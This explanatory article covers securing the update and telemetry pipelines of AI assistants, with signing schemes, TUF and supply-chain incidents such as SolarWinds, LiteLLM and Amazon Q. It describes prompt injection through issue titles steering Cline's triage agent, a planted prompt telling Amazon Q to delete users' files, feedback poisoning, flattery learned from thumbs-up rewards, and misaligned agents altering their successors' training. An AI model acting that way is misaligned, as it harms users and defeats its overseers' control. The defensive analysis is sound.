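# Securing the update and telemetry pipelines of deployed AI models and agents

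## The two pipelines and who attacks them

Companies that run AI models and agents (models that act through software, for instance by running commands or editing files) keep changing them long after release. An operator can replace a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, or change only the text and programs around them. An artifact is any file or text shipped as an update, and the update pipeline is the chain of people, machines and keys through which artifacts reach a deployed system. The telemetry pipeline carries ratings, conversations, logs and error reports from the deployed system back to its operator.

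Ordinary software also has update and telemetry pipelines, and much of the protection for AI pipelines comes from ordinary software security. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) argues that the old problems of software are returning in AI at a faster pace, and that Google's existing defences carry over with some adaptation. One difference it notes is that a model depends on its training datasets, much as a program depends on the code libraries it imports. If an assistant learns from its users, those datasets include the data collected through the telemetry pipeline.

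### One week of a coding assistant

Larch, a hypothetical coding assistant, runs on programmers' computers, where it reads their files, proposes edits and runs commands. Its model runs in the operator's data centre. On Monday the operator ships new model weights. On Tuesday an engineer edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. On Wednesday an outside company changes a bug-tracker search tool that Larch can call. The change also alters the tool definition, which is the name, description and input format that an agent uses to learn what a tool does. On Thursday Larch's program picks up a new version of a software package maintained by strangers. Throughout the week, ratings, conversations and error logs come back to the operator.

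| What moves | Who can change it | Who checks it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Training staff, and indirectly anyone whose data went into training | Automated tests, expert testers, a trial on a few users | Every answer to every user |
| System prompt | A product engineer, within minutes | A colleague and a set of tests | Tone, length and quality of all answers |
| Tool | The company that runs the tool | The operator, once, on first connecting it | What Larch does and where it sends data |
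| Software package | The package's maintainers, or whoever holds their publishing credentials | The package registry checks the credentials; the operator may scan the code | Anything the user's account can reach |
| Ratings | Any user | Filters and statistics | The next weights |
| Conversations | Any user, and the author of any file Larch read | Filters, some redaction | The next weights; users' privacy |
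| Error logs | Whoever controls the user's machine or the text that caused the error | Engineers, and increasingly AI agents | What the engineers change next |

Weights get the most scrutiny, at least in the cases that companies have described. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated tests, long sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant with a model named Composer, moves much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, adjusts the weights, runs the result through automated test suites and ships it. That leaves little time for anyone to try the new version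 and notice that something seems wrong.

The system prompt is even faster to change, which makes it the natural emergency fix. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT's answers worryingly flattering, OpenAI edited the prompt on a Sunday night; restoring the old weights then took about 24 hours. But a prompt edit can also do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problems. After users complained of declining quality, engineers ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

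Anthropic's *Data usage* describes what a real assistant, Claude Code, sends back. Usage metrics, without code or file paths, go to Anthropic, and error logs go to an outside supplier, Sentry. When a user runs the feedback command, Claude Code sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. A separate satisfaction survey records only a rating, which cannot be used for training. Individual subscribers choose whether Anthropic may train on their data, while the default for business customers is no. Whether a rating can affect new weights therefore depends on settings and contracts as much as on technology. In the example, Larch's operator trains on the ratings and conversations of every user who has agreed.

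### Hashes, keys and signatures

Larch's program must check that the file it has just downloaded is the one the operator approved. It starts with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a system prompt containing only the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and end in 4. Capitalising the first letter changes just one bit of the file, but the new hash begins 185f8db3 and ends in 9. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash, or find two different files that share one.

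A hash alone is not enough, because an intruder who can replace the file on the server can usually replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of matching keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every copy of Larch. RSA is one of three signature methods that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves. In a toy version, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is the number 7. To sign "hello", the operator takes the last digit of its hash, 4, raises it to the 7th power (16,384), divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, with the file as the signature. Larch cubes 16 (4,096), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the last digit of the hash it computes from the file. If somebody had changed the file to "Hello", Larch would have computed a 9 instead of a 4 and refused the update.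 Anyone could work out the private key from a public key this small, so real RSA keys have more than 600 digits. In practice, the operator also signs the whole hash.

A valid signature is therefore good evidence that someone holding the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the approval was wise or that the right person held the key. The security of the whole scheme depends, according to NIST, on keeping private keys secret. Hashes and signatures also cover only the data used to compute them. In February 2026 an unauthorised party published a version of Cline, another coding assistant. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the main program's SHA-256 hash matched that of the previous release. The only change was in a small settings file next to it, where a new line made every installation download a second, unrelated program.

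### How ratings become weights

Preference training is a form of reinforcement learning that uses people's opinions of a model's responses to train it. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Users never see most of these responses, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, on the ratings they have and use it to predict the rest. A user's thumbs-up therefore affects the weights indirectly. It slightly shifts the reward model's predictions, which affects every response scored with that model during training, including responses on subjects the user never raised.

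Training usually combines several competing reward signals, and their weights can matter more than any one rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1.0. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.68. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

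### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security sorts failures by which of three properties they break, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. For Larch, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read what the pipelines carry, such as unreleased weights or a customer's source code. Integrity means that nobody has made secret or unauthorized changes to the weights, the training data or the machines that handle them. Availability means that the service keeps running and that the operator can deliver an update, or reverse a bad one, when needed.

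Confidentiality failed in November 2025 when an attacker got into Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, and exported a dataset. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have included names, email addresses, rough locations and user IDs, but did not include conversations, passwords or keys. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the dataset on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel.

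The integrity failure occurred in the update pipeline. In July 2025 an intruder used an access token with too many permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and the release process automatically included the code in an official version. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), only a syntax error in the code kept it from running. AWS withdrew the version and published its SHA-256 hash, which can be used to identify copies of the malicious file.

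Availability can fail without any attacker. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI rolled out a new telemetry service, and all of its products were partly or wholly down for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to the service's settings, which made thousands of machines send resource-intensive requests to the system that administers them, overwhelming it. Engineers found the cause within minutes but could not remove the new service, because doing so required the system that was down. A test on a smaller group of machines had shown no problem.

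OpenAI's flattering model fits none of the three, because staff trained, reviewed and shipped it with full authority. A campaign of dishonest ratings could pass through the same authorised steps, but Banerjee and Aarne count such a campaign as an attack on integrity. That seems right, but it means a model's integrity can fail while every file in the update pipeline still matches its signature.

### Attackers by starting access

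An ordinary user of Larch has only an account, which is enough to rate answers, hold conversations and file bug reports. Banerjee and Aarne describe how users might gradually shift a model, without entering the company's systems, by repeatedly drawing out undesirable answers and giving them a thumbs-up. They present this attack, usually called feedback poisoning, as a possibility rather than a recorded case.

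Suppliers start with more access because the operator has already decided to accept the packages, tools, datasets or ready-made models they send. Attackers can also get in through a supplier that isn't malicious, as they did through Mixpanel. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that inspects each incoming artifact and the evidence about its origin, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. They concede that such checks cannot rule out a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions an attacker chose.

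An outside intruder has no standing access and must steal or find some, usually a credential, as in the Amazon Q case. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems. They largely set aside criminals looking for money, arguing that tampering with a model makes less money than ransomware or theft. Their judgement fits a leading lab's model weights better than it fits Larch, which runs on machines full of passwords and cloud keys that a thief can sell.

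An insider can attack the update pipeline without breaking in. An engineer authorised to sign releases can sign a malicious one, and the signature will verify on every user's machine. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior staff with hands-on access to training, and about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model is the approved one.

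The AI system itself could also be an attacker. Larch's engineers, like those at real AI companies, use their own assistant to write code, including the scripts that test and release the next Larch. A system with goals its developers did not intend could use that access to alter its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne list such misaligned agents as a separate class of attacker, and point out that companies that aim to automate their own AI research give these agents the opportunity. Such an agent has an insider's access, but it works on many tasks at once, and a personnel department cannot investigate its motives.

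### The loop

Larch's operator trains on the telemetry it collects, so the two pipelines form a loop, which at Cursor's pace repeats several times a day. Small flaws in how an operator processes telemetry can then change how the shipped model behaves. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, training pushed the model towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by scoring those calls as failures. The flaw didn't come from an attack, but someone who knew of such a flaw could have sent data designed to exploit it.

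User approval also influenced both the training and the testing of OpenAI's April 2025 model. OpenAI used thumbs-up data to help train the model, then counted thumbs-up ratings among the measures in the A/B test that helped approve it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. A check on a training signal is weak if it draws on the same source as that signal. Cutting off the telemetry would not solve this, though. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find the faults in Claude Code that its own tests had missed.

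An attacker can use telemetry to reach the update pipeline even if no model is trained on it. In December 2025 Cline set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public code repository, and let the agent run commands. Text in a report's title could steer the agent, which shared a cache with the nightly release job that held the publishing credentials. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and got no response until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Eight days later somebody used the exposed token to publish the altered package, which stayed available for about eight hours.

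## What a secure update system guarantees

Before Larch installs a file, a secure update system must verify that nobody has altered it, that the right party approved it, that it is the current version, and that it belongs with the other files Larch is using. A digital signature covers only alteration and approval. If version 8 of Larch's program fixes a security flaw in version 7, the operator's signature on version 7 is still valid, so an attacker can keep offering the flawed version for years.

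### Four guarantees and the attacks they stop

Tampering is the simplest attack. An intruder on the download server changes a line of the program, and every copy of Larch that doesn't check the file against a trustworthy hash will install the altered program.

Impersonation works when an updater accepts the wrong signer. Many updaters rely on certificates, in which a company called a certification authority confirms that a key belongs to a certain name. In 2001 one such company, VeriSign, issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, 2010). With that certificate, the attacker could sign a file as Microsoft, and the file's hash and signature would both pass verification.

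An updater that can't verify that a file is current is open to two attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends Larch an older version than the one it has, to bring back a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending files that Larch has already received, which hides the new release. A freeze is harder to notice because nothing on the machine changes and "no update available" is the usual result.

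Mix-and-match attacks combine genuine files that never belonged to the same release. Suppose the operator moves Larch's list of forbidden commands from the program into a separate rules file, which the security team maintains. If an attacker pairs the new program with an old, nearly empty rules file, the agent will have hardly any forbidden commands, even though both files have valid signatures.

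Samuel and colleagues examined the updaters of the time and found uneven protection against these last attacks. Ubuntu's updater, for example, signed its packages and the list of which ones belonged together, but had no protection against a freeze. None of the systems used signed files to show that an update was recent. Most of those that protected timeliness relied on a secure connection to the server, so their protection depended on a key stored on a machine facing the public internet.

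### How TUF divides the signing

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design that provides all four guarantees. It grew out of an updater for Tor, the anonymity software, and engineers later adapted it for cars under the name Uptane. TUF fetches and checks files but leaves installation to the updater. It works the same way whether a file holds a program, a system prompt or model weights.

TUF splits signing among four roles with separate keys. The root role signs a list of the keys that Larch should trust for every role, including root itself, and Larch ships with a copy of this list. The targets role signs the names, sizes and hashes of the files that users may install. It can also delegate part of that job, so Larch's operator might let the security team sign only the rules file. In a prototype for Python's public library collection, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000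 libraries its own delegated role, so a developer could release new versions of one library but could not replace anyone else's.

When several teams sign separate targets lists, an attacker could try to combine a new list from one team with an old list from another. The snapshot role prevents this by signing the current version numbers of all the lists. The timestamp role signs a short file containing the hash of the latest snapshot.

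All these signed files expire. The Update Framework's *Security* states that trust should lapse unless someone renews it. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp should expire after a day or two if the servers that distribute the files synchronise daily, and that the root list should last several years so that a computer that has been off for a long time can still catch up.

A machine has to renew the timestamp automatically, so the timestamp key stays online, where an intruder can reach it more easily. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason to keep the timestamp and snapshot separate, since the snapshot key can then stay offline, for instance on a disconnected computer. The specification requires the root and targets keys to stay offline. That rule suits a program with monthly releases, but the weights of Cursor's Composer can change every five hours,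 and at that pace people would have to fetch the offline keys about five times a day. An operator releasing that often will be tempted to break the rule by putting the targets keys online.

### What Larch checks

When Larch looks for an update, it works through the signed files in a fixed order, checking signatures and expiry dates as it goes.

1. Larch notes the time and looks for a newer root list. If it holds version 3, it asks for version 4 and accepts it only if enough of the keys in version 3, and enough of those in version 4, have signed it. It repeats this until it finds no newer version.
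2. It downloads the timestamp file and rejects it if the version number is lower than the last one it accepted.
3. It downloads the snapshot, whose hash must match the one in the timestamp file. No targets list may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared.
4. It downloads the targets list, whose version number must match the one in the snapshot.
5. It downloads the new program, stopping at the size in the targets list, and compares the hash. Only then does the updater get the file.

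If an attacker keeps replaying Monday's files and the timestamp lasts a day, Larch will find an expired timestamp on Tuesday and can report a possible freeze. It still won't get the update, because anyone who controls the connection can block it. The specification leaves the response to the application, so the operator has to decide whether Larch should warn the user, carry on or stop running commands. Expiry also depends on a correct clock, so an attacker who can set the computer's clock back can keep old files from expiring.

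Sometimes the operator wants to return to an old version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues that protection against rollback attacks must allow this, and proposes REBOUND, a system that permits authorised rollbacks and records the justification for each in a tamper-evident log. TUF already supports a simpler method, because its version numbers apply to the signed lists, not to the files. The operator can sign a new targets list, number 9, that contains the hash of program version 7.

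TUF's guarantees also apply to one repository at a time. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that TUF can't prove which registry distributed a package. If Larch takes some packages from the operator's private registry and others from a public one, the operator has to set rules for which registry may supply which packages.

### When a thief has some of the keys

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys, assuming the attacker can also answer Larch's update requests. They call the snapshot role "release", but the design is the same.

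| Roles whose keys the attacker holds | Install malicious files? | Hide new releases? | Mix versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another signed list expires | No |
| Snapshot, targets or both | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root list expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root list expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

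Separating the roles provides less protection if the operator automates the snapshot role as well as the timestamp role, which Samuel and colleagues expected some projects to do. An attacker who compromises the server that signs both then needs only the targets keys to install malicious files. The targets and root roles therefore benefit most from threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of different keys to sign.

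Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key, and that the thefts are independent. If the system has only one key, the thief has a 5% chance of compromising it. If the role has three keys and any two must sign, the thief has to steal at least two. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of stealing exactly two keys is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.71%. The chance of stealing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01%. The total is about 0.7%, a seventh of the risk with one key. Requiring both keys in a two-key system would lower the risk to 0.25%, but losing either key would leave the operator unable to sign anything.

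The gain disappears if all three keys sit in one build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished release. A thief with a 5% chance of breaking into that system has a 5% chance of getting every key. Even a small shared weakness reduces the gain. If the keys are on separate machines but there is a 1% chance that one rogue administrator can reach them all, the total risk rises to about 1.7%, and the administrator accounts for more than half of it.

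Attackers may be able to get malicious software signed without stealing the keys. In August 2008 an intruder got into a Red Hat system for signing software and signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed the key was safe because the hardware holding it released it only to someone physically present. Samuel and colleagues treat this kind of misuse as equivalent to a stolen key, since an updater can't distinguish the two. Requiring three people to sign with separate keys adds no protection if they all sign whatever the build system produces and intruders have already altered that system, as they did at the software company SolarWinds. The signers need some independent way to check what they are signing.

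Software errors can also defeat the scheme. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) describes a flaw in go-tuf, a version of TUF written in the Go programming language. A compromised or misconfigured repository could set the number of required signatures to zero, effectively turning off signature checking.

### Replacing a stolen key

If a thief steals a targets key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root list that replaces the stolen key. Copies of Larch that receive the new list stop trusting the old key. Changing the root keys takes signatures from both the old and the new sets. For example, if the old list requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list needs signatures from at least two old keys and three new ones. A laptop that has missed several changes downloads each root list in order until it reaches the latest one.

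A thief may also have published lists with very high version numbers, so that every later genuine release looks like a rollback. Larch recovers by deleting its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root list changes the keys for those roles.

Fedora, a version of Linux, had no such arrangement when an intruder compromised its signing server in August 2008. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have obtained. Anyone with the old key could have sent users a different key in the same way.

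TUF has no comparable remedy if a thief gets enough root keys to meet the threshold. The operator must then deliver new keys by some other trusted route, and the specification advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over users' machines.

### Transparency logs

Thresholds don't help if the authorised signers approve a malicious release, perhaps a special version of Larch for one customer. A transparency log makes it harder to keep such a release secret. It is a public, append-only list of signed artifacts, and the operator can program Larch to refuse anything that isn't on it. Examples include Rekor, which is part of the Sigstore set of signing tools, and Go's checksum database, which records the hashes of Go packages.

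It would be impractical for every user to download the whole list, so these logs use a Merkle tree. For example, a log might contain four releases, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The log's software hashes a and b together to get g, c and d to get h, and then g and h to get a single root hash, which the log's operator signs and publishes. To prove that the third release is on the list, the log has to supply only d and g. Larch computes c from the file it downloaded, hashes c with d to get h, hashes g with h, and compares the result with the published root hash.

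Doubling the number of releases adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is about a million, a proof for a million releases takes about 20 hashes. With SHA-256 that is 640 bytes, compared with 32 million bytes for the full list of hashes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies a log for website certificates, describes a similar proof that a log has only grown since an earlier date. For a million entries, that proof takes at most 21 hashes.

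A dishonest log operator could still show the victim one list and everybody else another, and both would pass these tests. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) is more optimistic about Go's database because independent parties check it continuously. Those checks protect users only if the independent parties see the same root hash as the users do. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a Merkle-tree log for agents that use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common interface to outside tools. Its protection also depends on someone saving the root hashes outside the system.

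Anyone with the right key can add a malicious release to a log that is run honestly, but the entry can't be hidden afterwards. Trail of Bits, a security company, warns that much of this benefit is lost if nobody monitors new entries. Larch's operator could run a program that compares every new entry under Larch's name with an internal record of approved releases. Trail of Bits has been preparing a tool of this kind, rekor-monitor, to alert package maintainers when someone uses their identity unexpectedly.

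Even a company that watches the logs can miss things. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority named Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare says that it learned of them from outside reports and has no evidence of misuse. In iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare explains that it had too many names and certificates to review by hand and had left alerts off for some domains because its monitoring was so noisy. An operator with one product and a few releases a day has far fewer entries to check.

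### Whether the content is safe

A file can pass all of these checks and still be harmful. In 2021 an attacker copied BoltDB, a popular Go database package, added code for remotely controlling users' machines, and published it under a nearly identical name. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reports that Go's official download service stored a copy of the malicious package. TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online* reports that it went unnoticed for about three years. Comparing the stored copy with its hash in Go's log would not have exposed it, because the copy had not changed since publication. BoltDB's maintainers wouldn't have found it by watching the log for their package's name, either.

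TUF has the same limit. Samuel and colleagues assume that the developers' internal processes are secure, and their design doesn't cover what the developers approve. With ordinary software, a reviewer can at least read the source code. Model weights are just numbers, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that no generally effective method exists for detecting backdoors introduced during training. A hash of the weights identifies the model but doesn't show that it is trustworthy.

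## Compromised publishers and software packages

An attacker who takes over a publisher can approve malware as that publisher, so Larch's updater can make every check correctly and still install it. Most of the packages in a program like Larch come from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A publisher usually keeps its code in a GitHub repository. Its build system turns the code into a package and uses a credential to upload it to the registry.

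An attacker who steals a publisher's credential can upload a malicious package directly to the registry. The package then contains code that isn't in the repository. If the attacker gets into the repository or the build system instead, the publisher's own machines build the malicious package, sign it if they normally sign releases, and upload it.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a US company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into its build system and installed a program that swapped one source file for an altered copy whenever a build of Orion began. The program put the original back afterwards, so engineers looking at their own code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered builds and sent them out as routine updates from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one.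 The attack came to light only in December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

Every copy of the compromised SolarWinds update matched its hash and had a valid signature. The approval guarantee failed because SolarWinds had approved its own source code, but its key signed something else. Protecting the key better would not have helped. SolarWinds could have caught the swap by building the same source on a second, separately managed machine and comparing the hashes. This works only for reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces exactly the same bytes, and many builds are not reproducible.

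### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Python developers install it through a small package called agent-framework, which mainly pulls in the packages that contain the actual code. The agent-framework package gets about 192,000 downloads a month, according to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026).

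At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, an attacker published version 1.26.1 with an added program that steals credentials. SafeDep, which scans new packages for malware, flagged it 22 minutes later. PyPI had stopped offering it by 21:08, when the attacker published version 1.26.2, containing much the same program under different file names. SafeDep flagged this version within four minutes. By about 21:30 neither version was available, according to Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*. Removing the first release had not revoked the attacker's access, so the attacker was able to publish the second 33 minutes after the first.

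Developers could become victims without using the framework, because both versions added a small file that Python reads whenever it starts. The stealer therefore ran every time anything started Python in that environment. It collected passwords and keys from files, settings and other running programs, and requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The attacker had named the stealer's files to look like ordinary diagnostics and telemetry, and the framework kept working. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) relays a warning from the security company JFrog that even uninstalling the package could run the stealer once more, because the uninstaller starts Python.

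Nobody has published a count of victims. Developers download agent-framework about 270 times an hour on average, which would mean about 200 downloads in 45 minutes, though some would have been of older versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through the free tier of a public web service, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50 transmissions. That is a small number for such a popular package, but a single transmission can contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

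Users had no cryptographic way to tell Microsoft's releases from the attacker's. PyPI can store a signed attestation of which repository and build process produced a given file. Neither the malicious versions nor 1.26.0, the clean release from 12 November, had one, so a user who required attestations would have had to reject 1.26.0 too.

Each malicious release also lacked a source code file, which every release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 had included alongside the installable one. Read found no release numbered 1.26.1 in Microsoft's GitHub repository and no malicious code in its main branch. A program that compared new PyPI releases with GitHub before installing them would have stopped this attack, but it would also raise some false alarms when publishers label their releases carelessly.

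The approval guarantee failed again, but for a simpler reason than at SolarWinds. PyPI checks whether an uploader has permission, and someone who should not have had permission did. SafeDep found that one of the package's two listed maintainers was an account created on the day of the attack. That suggests the account uploaded the file, but PyPI doesn't publish who uploads files, and nobody has explained how the account got its access. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft had not explained it by 22 November.

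Attestations would have stopped the direct uploads if Microsoft had attached one to every release and users' installers had required them. The prototype by Samuel and colleagues, which gave each Python library its own signing role, might also have stopped the uploads. An attacker who controlled only a PyPI account could not have signed a release unless the account could also replace the signing key.

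In May 2026, an attacker had already uploaded three malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching GitHub releases for these versions either. SafeDep sees no evidence that the same people were responsible, but both attacks worked because PyPI accepted files that Microsoft's build system had never produced.

### Pinning the packages underneath

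Pinning means accepting only one exact version or hash of an artifact until someone approves a change. Developers who had pinned agent-framework to version 1.26.0 did not receive either malicious release. They were still exposed to the next malicious release because version 1.26.0 installs other packages, not all of which were pinned.

Version 1.26.0 of agent-framework requires exactly version 1.26.0 of the framework's core package. With the options that agent-framework selects, the core package accepts any release below 2.0 of four other packages, including those for OpenAI's models and the Redis database. SafeDep found that on 18 November the suspicious account could still publish releases of all four, so a malicious release of any of them would have reached everyone who newly installed the supposedly safe version. None of the four had a new release by then.

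Suppose Larch's engineers choose 20 packages, which pull in another 180. If they pin only the 20, the other 180 can change between builds without anyone at the company deciding to change them. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of all 200, and the installer rejects anything else. But a lock file doesn't check whether those versions are safe, so one made at 20:40 on 17 November could have pinned the malware. It also keeps old security flaws in place until someone approves an upgrade.

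LiteLLM lets programs send requests to many companies' models through a single interface, so other AI software often depends on it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, which stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers running its official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its packages to fixed versions. People who installed an agent framework or an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM.

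LiteLLM's own build system used an unpinned copy of Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for security flaws, so it always installed the newest version (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*). Attackers had compromised Trivy through an automated job that ran strangers' proposed code with access to the project's secrets. A Python security advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. In March, while the investigation continued, LiteLLM said only that it believed this was the cause.

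The code on GitHub was clean, so approval failed in much the same way as it later did for agent-framework. Pinning Trivy to a known version and hash would have kept the altered scanner out. Even without pinning, LiteLLM could have limited the damage by running the scanner on a machine without access to the publishing token, which a scanner doesn't need.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

In *Security Townhall Updates*, published after the March attack, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and technology chief, Jaff, promised isolated build environments, short-lived credentials and release audits. The company also began signing its Docker images. Seven months later, its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to the company.

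The attack began in May, when an employee mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff soon noticed and overwrote the file, but nobody revoked the key. The agents needed GitHub access to propose code changes, and the company had given them a token belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation instead of a limited account.

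On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the agent system and took the owner's token. The attacker used this token to run jobs that extracted other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository, first proposing this as an ordinary change. After failing to get the change approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

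The attacker still had to get past LiteLLM's release controls. A release normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters on 21 October. The Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

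This is the closest of the recent cases to SolarWinds. The release would have passed a signature check. It would also have met a rule that two people must approve each release, because the approvals came from two real accounts. Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack, as would giving the agents a token that could only propose changes, which is all they needed. Requiring the office device might also have stopped it, but Wang concedes that someone with the owner's token could have removed that requirement. An approval rule is therefore only as strong as the protection on the account that can change it. The owner's token would not have given access to a signing key kept outside GitHub, like the offline targets key in TUF.

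In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which the build system proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. This leaves no long-lived key to steal. The change would not have prevented the October release, because the company's own build system signed it and the attacker never needed to steal the key.

### Amazon Q

The intruder who altered Amazon Q in July 2025 also relied on the vendor's normal release process, which picked up the malicious code from the assistant's public GitHub repository. The code never ran. News reports described it as a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

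Comparing the release with the repository would not have revealed the malicious code, because both contained it. Approval failed earlier, when code entered the repository without a proper review. A read-only token would have blocked the intruder. An engineer comparing the new release with the previous one would probably have noticed a plain-English instruction to wipe a computer. Automated scanners may be worse at catching such text, because many look for suspicious program code, and a destructive prompt can closely resemble an agent's ordinary instructions.

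### Publishing without stored passwords

Registries have tried to make stolen tokens less useful through Trusted Publishing. The owner of a package tells the registry which repository and which automated job may publish it. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived, signed token that identifies the repository and job, and the registry accepts the upload if these match the owner's settings. The owner therefore doesn't have to store a publishing password that a thief could use months later.

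Trusted Publishing would have blocked a thief who had only a PyPI token, as in LiteLLM's March attack. But in October the attacker worked through GitHub accounts, and someone who can change the approved job, or the code it builds, can change what the job publishes. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, therefore overstates the protection when it concludes that an attacker can't use a compromised developer account to publish malware under this arrangement.

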